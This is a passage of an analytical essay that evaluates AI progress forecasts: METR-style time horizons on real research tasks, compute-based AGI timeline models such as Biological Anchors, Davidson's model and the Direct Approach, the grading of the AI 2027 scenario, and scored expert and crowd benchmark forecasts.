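The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated for software, a horizon would have grown 3.2-fold over these seven months. The 50% horizon grew almost that fast, but the 80% horizon grew far more slowly.

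The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

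Naam compares these horizons with estimates based on the ECI, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's, or about six hours. Errors in the conversion can't explain most of the gap, because METR directly measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, which is already 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

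#### Whose time counts

METR's human completion times are closer to a newcomer's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what an experienced professional does in a working day. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's generalists.

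If the times at OpenAI and Google are those of their own experienced researchers, this difference could account for up to a factor of ten in Naam's comparison. The remaining gaps would be 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings. That is still a substantial overestimate, but at four months per doubling it equals about eight months of progress, compared with about 20 for the full gaps.

#### How OpenAI judged success

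The September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and that OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Leaving out those cases could bias the success rate in either direction. If 60 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%.

People also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months to July. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam says that OpenAI had updated its method, so combining the two sets of figures into one trend would be risky.

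Some requests fail however good the AI is, because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool breaks. If this happens to one request in ten, the AI must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve above, that would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its length. If it happened to one in five, the AI would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%. Benchmarks avoid most of this problem because their designers check that each task can be done.

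Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. His figure matches the 16 minutes in the table partly by coincidence, since the table's figure isn't adjusted this way. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between the two companies' figures may mean little.

#### Which tasks researchers delegate

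Unlike the tasks in a benchmark, the tasks researchers give agents can change. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If monitoring rose from 30% to 70% of a mix of these two types of task, overall success would rise from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the AI.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where the use of agents for monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the success rate for technical questions was 72%, and the company warned that changes in delegation might explain part of the rise in success. But researchers also began to delegate more ambitious tasks, which would hold success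 rates down.

These problems affect Naam's claim about growth more than his claim about the level. He argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rough estimates above also show this shortfall at 80%, but a much smaller one at 50%. It seems reasonable to expect AI agents to become useful on longer tasks while remaining unreliable on many short ones.

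Epoch AI had argued that short horizons on real work shouldn't be surprising, because horizons vary by orders of magnitude from task to task. That is a fair defence of METR's measurements, but in making it Epoch concedes Naam's main point about forecasts. Anyone who applies a software benchmark's horizon to real research assumes that the two have similar levels. OpenAI's data are good evidence against that assumption, though they don't show that progress is slow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

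### False premises about a field

Forecasters can reason directly about the work they want to predict instead of applying a trend from another field. Their forecasts then depend on how they describe that work, and the description may be wrong or soon out of date.

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible different jobs were to computerisation. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Frey and Osborne assumed that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. This reasonably described most software at the time, but language models learn from examples and now perform many tasks for which nobody has written such rules.

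Frey and Osborne also expected computers to do relatively well where success is easy to measure. That prediction has held up better, because developers can use reinforcement learning when they can check the answers. A forecast can therefore rank some tasks correctly even if its explanation is wrong, but the explanation would mislead anyone who used it to decide which tasks AI could never do.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

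For his advice to be right, AI had to read scans better than radiologists, reading scans had to make up nearly all of the job, and hospitals had to be willing to hand it over. But radiologists also discuss findings with other doctors, advise on which scan a patient needs and carry out some procedures. If someone in 2016 had been 90% sure that AI would meet the first condition within ten years and had given even odds to each of the other two, the probability that hospitals would no longer need new radiologists would have been about 23%, assuming the three were independent. Hinton's expertise in image recognition was relevant mainly to the first condition.

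#### From subfields to all of AI

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from these narrow judgements to a much broader conclusion, that human-level AI was a century or more away.

For example, if an expert answered 10%, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at a constant pace. But if each 20-year period brought three times as much progress as the one before, it would take less than 40 years. We can't infer which pace to expect from the experts' answers about the past. Those answers also depend on what each expert means by 10% of the way.

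Another weakness of Hanson's method was that it treated general AI as the sum of separate subfields, each advancing through its own research. Language models brought progress in many of these subfields at once. Even if the experts were right about how slowly their subfields had moved, they may have had little basis for predicting a method that came from outside them. The forecast covers too long a period to have failed outright, but it now looks far too slow.

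A later economic forecast has a similar weakness. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to automation by language models, and 23% of those are worth automating, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Costs fall by about 15% on these tasks, which raises productivity on them by 17.6%, so the overall gain is

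0.046 × 0.176 = 0.8%.

If AI became able to do half of all tasks, and half of those were worth automating, the same formula would give 4.4%. Acemoglu's forecast depends on the range of tasks AI can do staying much as it was when researchers assessed it. The forecast may still prove accurate, since the ten years aren't over and adoption can be slow.

### Tasks AI can't do yet

Erdil uses cases like these to argue for using different forecasting methods for different tasks. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that it can't do, or does very badly, he recommends reasoning about their difficulty, using questions such as how much computation the human brain needs for the task, how much training data exists and how hard it is to check whether an answer is right.

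The main argument for this division is that extrapolation misses breakthroughs, as it did in the training experiments. Extending a straight line through scores near zero could put success decades or centuries away. Forecasters may also fail to consider the right tasks. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could do. It leaves out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

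But low scores can sometimes show a trend. In log odds, a rise from 1% to 5% is as large as a rise from 50% to 84%, and a forecaster could extend that trend like any other if she had enough attempts to measure it. With only 100 attempts at each date, she would expect one success and then five, a difference that might easily be chance. Scoring each step separately, as AISI does with its simulated network attack, can also help. Whether a task counts as one that AI "can't do" therefore depends partly on how it is scored.

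Erdil's division also seems less clear when applied to past forecasts. He treats Frey and Osborne as extrapolators because they assumed that future computers would be good at the same sorts of tasks as existing ones. But they also had a theory of what makes a task difficult for a computer, and the theory was wrong, so their forecast shows how reasoning about difficulty can fail. The record of such reasoning is hard to judge, too. Erdil's most famous example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date that hasn't arrived yet.

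One of Erdil's own predictions, that AI will master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, is easier to check. He bases it on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find effortless. Evolution has had far longer to make human brains efficient at seeing and moving than at doing science, so AI has less of a disadvantage in science.

The differences between horizons mostly fit this order. In 2025, models could answer science questions that take experts an hour or more, but they failed at computer-use tasks that take people longer than a minute or two. In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The two-minute horizon for making coffee also fits the order. This is only modest support for Erdil's method, because AI's weakness at physical tasks was already well known when he wrote.

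Erdil's preference for extrapolation where AI has some competence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. AI could already do short cybersecurity tasks reliably when AISI fitted its trends, and the next models still exceeded those trends. At OpenAI, the result depends on whether one extends the 50% or the 80% horizon. Nobody seems to have scored both of Erdil's methods on the same tasks, which would be the fairest test.

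Erdil's reasoning about difficulty is also more useful for predicting the order of advances than their dates. Someone who accepts Moravec's paradox has a reason to expect AI to design experiments before it can carry them out in an ordinary laboratory, but can't tell from the paradox whether the delay will be two years or twenty. To estimate the delay, a forecaster would need either early results from laboratory robots or an assumption about how quickly better algorithms will make up for AI's disadvantage.

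## Models that turn compute trends into dates for general AI

Forecasters need similar assumptions to predict when general AI will arrive. Most project how much compute developers will have each year, estimate how much general AI would take, and find the first year in which developers will have enough.

The earliest models compared computer speed with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. According to Erdil, Kurzweil put this number at about 10^16 and used Moore's law to get his date of 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, but by 1999 he had changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Computers had kept improving between the two predictions, so the thirty-year revision suggests that the compute trend is a weak guide to the date without a firm idea of what general AI requires.

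### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, as well as to run it. We can describe the method in five steps, drawing partly on Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a neural network that does the same amount.
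3. Reduce that requirement for each later year, because better algorithms need less compute.
4. Project how much compute a developer could afford each year, from its price and from how much companies will spend.
5. Find the year in which affordable compute reaches the requirement.

Nobody knows the answer to step 2, so Cotra made several guesses, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. One was based on a network on the scale of the brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days. A far larger one was based on all the computation that animals did during the evolution of humans.

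If developers have C FLOP in 2020 and effective compute grows g-fold a year, they reach a requirement of R after

log(R/C) / log(g) years.

Training GPT-3, a leading AI model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The table uses this figure as C, with three made-up compute requirements for general AI and two growth rates.

| Compute required, with 2020 algorithms | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
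|---|---|---|
| 10^32 FLOP | 2043 | 2029 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2050 | 2032 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2058 | 2035 |

Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds about seven and a half years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one. Switching between the two growth rates moves the date by 14 to 23 years. Cotra's actual model spread probability over many requirements, but its date was sensitive to growth in the same way.

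Steps 3 and 4 extend measured trends. The main premises linking those trends to general AI are in step 2, where Cotra assumed that a network trained with enough compute would have general ability and that the amount needed can be estimated from the brain.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's help with AI research. As AI takes over more research tasks, effective compute grows faster, which lets developers train AI that can take over still more tasks. His endpoint is AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

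How quickly AI goes from doing some tasks to doing all of them depends on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than fairly hard ones. Suppose AI that can do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap would take ten years. Closing it in three would require average growth of about 22-fold a year, so AI would have to speed up that growth a great deal. Astral Codex Ten reported that Davidson estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

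The feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. It also required more assumptions, such as how much automating a given share of research speeds up research overall. Davidson did not work out whether companies would profit from the necessary investment, which he considered a significant weakness.

### How the inputs fared

John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data from 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of his criticisms also apply to biological anchors. Scott Alexander drew on these criticisms in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026.

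| Input | What Cotra and Davidson assumed | What Crox found from Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Rapid growth | Close to their assumption |
| Price of compute | Steady fall | Close to their assumption |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs grew longer, which added to compute |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |

Together, Epoch AI's figures imply that compute grew about 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold. Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

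Holding compute growth at 3.6-fold a year isolates the effect of the algorithmic error. Effective compute then grows 4.7-fold a year with the old figure for algorithms and 10.8-fold with the new one. The faster growth shortens the wait by 35%, however much effective compute general AI requires. A 30-year wait from 2020 shrinks to about 19.5 years, which moves the date from 2050 to roughly 2040. This is a simplification, because growth this fast may not last that long.

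Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, or improved about 1.7-fold a year. She then chose a slower rate for general AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. On a log scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error.

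The rest of the error came from the choice of task, which was matching a 2012 image classifier. That had become easy, and later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Evidence from more domains would probably not have corrected the estimate. Cotra also had a summary of progress in six other fields, where the compute needed had halved every 13 to 36 months, a 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold improvement each year. She had no reason to think that the most advanced language models would improve faster than any of these.

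Alexander concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project of this kind. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have favoured a reasonable-sounding date, in which case a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would have led to lower estimates for other parameters. We can't rule this out, but Cotra admitted that she had done little research on algorithms, so a simple mistake is at least as likely.

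General AI has not arrived, so a date in the 2050s could still prove right. It looks too late because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra herself moved to 2040 in 2022, but those forecasts could all be wrong. The model's inputs have since been tested, and its premise that AI would improve mainly through more effective compute has held up well. It is not yet known whether the anchors correctly estimate how much compute general AI needs.

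### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected all the anchors. He argued that nobody could estimate what general AI would require because nobody understood how it would work, and that averaging uninformed guesses would not produce a reliable estimate. A new method could also change how much compute AI needs, even if researchers had measured the brain accurately.

Defenders of the report replied that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions that were not in the report. They saw its compute estimates as one input for judging when general AI would arrive, and did not claim that developers would build AI by copying the brain or rerunning evolution.

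Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, account for over 90% of the evolution anchor's total, and critics took this as a sign that the number had nothing to do with AI. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, the network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the date.

His answer addresses errors in the size of the compute estimate. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only three years. But Yudkowsky argued that the premise connecting brains to AI might be false, in which case the middle anchor would be no better than the others. Progress since 2020 supports Yudkowsky on one detail, since reasoning models gained a lot from inference-time compute, which changed what a given amount of training could achieve.

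### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 uses scaling laws, rather than the brain, to estimate how much compute a language model would need to write scientific papers that readers can't tell from human ones. Epoch AI chose science because it thought automating science was the most likely way for software to become transformative, that is, to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method through a game in which a judge reads a text and decides whether a person or an AI wrote it.

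The loss formula tells us how much an ideal judge must read. Let L be the model's loss and E the floor. If a person wrote the text, each token adds on average L − E to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author. This is Good's weight of evidence in different units. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or 2.2, so the judge needs about

2.2 / (L − E) tokens.

With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.246 above the irreducible loss, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens to tell its text from human text. Human judges need more text, and Epoch AI allows for this with a "slowdown factor" that it has not measured.

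Suppose the slowdown factor is 10 and a paper has 7,000 tokens. An ideal judge must need at least 700 tokens, so the model's loss must be within about 0.003 of the floor. If we extend the loss formula and use the best split between model size and data, reaching that loss takes roughly 10^36 FLOP with the published constants but 10^33 with the corrected ones. The two sets of constants gave almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but their compute estimates here differ by a factor of about 500. Convergence Analysis notes that correcting the scaling law makes Epoch AI's dates earlier.

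Epoch AI used probability distributions for the slowdown factor and for the amount of text that must pass as human, and combined them with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The algorithmic projection started from the rate of progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown factor and the amount of text, and found that the dates were fairly sensitive to both.

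The measured part of this forecast is the loss of models trained on web text. To get from there to a date, one has to assume that:

- the fitted floor is the true unpredictability of human writing;
- the law still holds at a billion or more times Chinchilla's compute;
- it applies to scientific papers as well as web pages;
- an AI that can imitate a scientist's writing can do the science.

The last assumption is doubtful because a model could write a convincing account of an experiment it couldn't carry out. But AI might transform science long before its papers could pass as human-written, so Epoch AI regards the requirement as an upper limit.

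Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, but this is only weak evidence against a model that gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then. The Bayes factor in favor of a model that gave it a 1% chance is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is less than half a deciban.

### Erdil's estimate

Erdil uses the brain to show what is sufficient for general AI. A brain does roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn by that age. The largest training runs passed that amount around 2023, and for most tasks developers have as much data as a person sees. He argues that developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

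Evolution found such an algorithm, and the physical limits on computation imply that it used much less than 10^45 FLOP. Erdil estimates that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025. He then assumes that the total needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between the amount already used and 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will have covered three more orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^30, the chance of success is

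3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

He halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong. This is the same calculation as for guaranteed support, with a 50% chance that the premise holds.

| Compute used so far | Upper limit | Chance by 2030 | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 10^45 FLOP | 20% | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^45 FLOP | 16% | 8% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 10^40 FLOP | 30% | 15% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^40 FLOP | 21% | 11% |

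The answer changes by less than a factor of two across the table, even though the limits move by factors of 10,000 and 100,000. It depends far more on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. With the limits in the top row, the chance by 2030, before halving, is 36% if the probability falls steadily from the lowest order of magnitude to zero at the highest, and 4% if it rises steadily from zero instead. If we spread the probability evenly over FLOP rather than over their logarithm, the chance is about one in a trillion.

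All these figures are based on the same facts about brains and computers. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm is a sensible way to express ignorance about orders of magnitude, but Norton's warning against deriving probabilities from ignorance applies here. Erdil thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because developers could use a worse algorithm and compensate with more compute for training and running the AI. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss human-level AI by 2030, but we can't use it to determine whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

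### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario that ends in superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, had written a similar scenario in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls that earlier scenario a basically reasonable history of the next four years, though he was involved in AI 2027.

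A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its pace matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by the time they published it, their median dates were later than 2027.

The scenario was detailed, which made it easy to check. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared it with what had happened and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

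| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group got 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. The mean over the individual predictions was 75%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in one version of the group's forecast and at 66% of the pace in another, which contained an error when published. The score for AI's effect on research productivity was very low. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that effect was in early 2025. During 2026, the group revised the overall figure towards 75%.

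The group turned the grade into a date by dividing the scenario's timings by 0.65. The scenario's 2027, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. The division moves that to 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group put the same period at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method assumes that if the scenario was too fast by some factor in its first year, it will be too fast by the same factor later, when AI is supposed to be doing the research.

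### A year of revisions

The group's forecasts moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, its new model put superintelligence in 2034, about three years later than before, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software engineering that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

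These dates relied on METR's time horizon, and the group came to see large problems with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. With an invented doubling time of six months, a speed-up of 5 would take three doublings, or 18 months, and a speed-up of 20 would take 31 months. The method still has to assume what level counts as full automation, but that level is now defined by programming work itself rather than by a benchmark.

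In November 2026, METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided developers didn't deliberately slow down much. Lifland's previous median had been around 2030. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

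| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress, measured as AI's skill in choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep accelerating progress | During 2027 |
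| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share much of their data. Several start from Anthropic's figures or from METR's estimate for Anthropic, so an error there would move many of the dates together. METR's range for the overall pace is also wide. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution could be as low as 1.24-fold or as high as 2.6-fold. OpenAI measured only a small acceleration.

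In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If a rival model had given 40%, the new estimate would favor the rival by a Bayes factor of at least 10. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate makes the full model fit, but those runs still share whatever assumptions made the estimate so unexpected. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

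Others who accept METR's findings are less sure of the date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that people should have responded months earlier to what the companies were reporting by moving their dates forward. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole approach because AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI is far behind the AI 2027 scenario.

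We can soon check the forecast for 2027, although one outcome will be only weak evidence about which forecasters are better. The forecast assumes that developers won't slow down substantially, so if they do, its date will remain untested.

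## Expert and crowd forecasts checked against outcomes

We can now check many short-term AI forecasts, such as predictions of the following year's best score on a mathematics test, but not yet forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

### Steinhardt's benchmark questions

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, for small cash prizes.

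| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams from high school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the outcomes independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two or more misses.

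The MATH forecast was too low only because Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the deadline of 30 June. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Minerva had come out a day later. Extending the trend in MATH scores wouldn't have predicted Minerva's result either. In 2021, MATH's creators had noted that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

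Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He based the MATH forecast partly on trends and partly on a list of specific ways models could improve, with an estimated gain for each (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The MATH score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. Most of the improvements on his list happened, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too.

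Steinhardt judged that users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU scores that were far too low. Steinhardt's results suggest that detailed knowledge of a field can produce good forecasts, but they cover only two questions, and he graded his own forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

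Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people to forecast questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

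The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
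| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If we treat the four outcomes as independent, they favour the experts by a Bayes factor of about 65 (18 decibans). But all four depended on better language models, so they may be closer to one independent outcome than to four. One outcome of average strength would give a factor of only 2.8 (4.5 decibans).

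Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. Steinhardt says this was because they hadn't foreseen Minerva, and that the experts may have heard of it in time.

The experts may also have been generally optimistic about technology in their own fields. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Expecting more progress than the superforecasters made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

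Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose average accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

### People against simple trends

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules on the tournament's questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

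This comparison pools all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change does well on such questions, but it would have done terribly on MATH. No published study seems to score simple trend extrapolation against people on AI questions alone, although this would be the most direct test of whether forecasters should trust trends or judgement. To also settle whether broad evidence is better than narrow evidence, the test would need to include both a trend pooled over many fields and each question's own trend.

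We can compare trend-based and crowd forecasts on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues' trend-based forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high. At about the same time, a survey by the website AI Digest gave a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025, so the two errors were nearly the same.

A second comparison should soon be possible. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested AI on forecasting questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and AI's scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that pace, AI would close the gap in 1.25 years. FRI projected that this would happen in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

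FRI later asked superforecasters when they expected this to happen, and published the survey in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes FRI's summary of their answers as "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Both the company and the superforecasters have an obvious interest in the question.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

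AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during that period, and the starting levels in the table include o3's scores. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
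|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
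| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change from the starting levels would have missed by 30 points, so the crowd showed skill by that measure. But no change is a weak baseline for AI benchmarks, and AI Digest's results don't include a score for a forecast that extended each benchmark's trend.

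Forecasters' explanations suggest where they went wrong. On Cybench, the benchmark they underestimated most, Epoch AI found that many had not extended the existing trend. They argued that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid reporting high scores that might make their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters had sensible reasons to expect rapid progress, including that companies trained models specifically for it, but they forecast too high a score. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down because it estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were.

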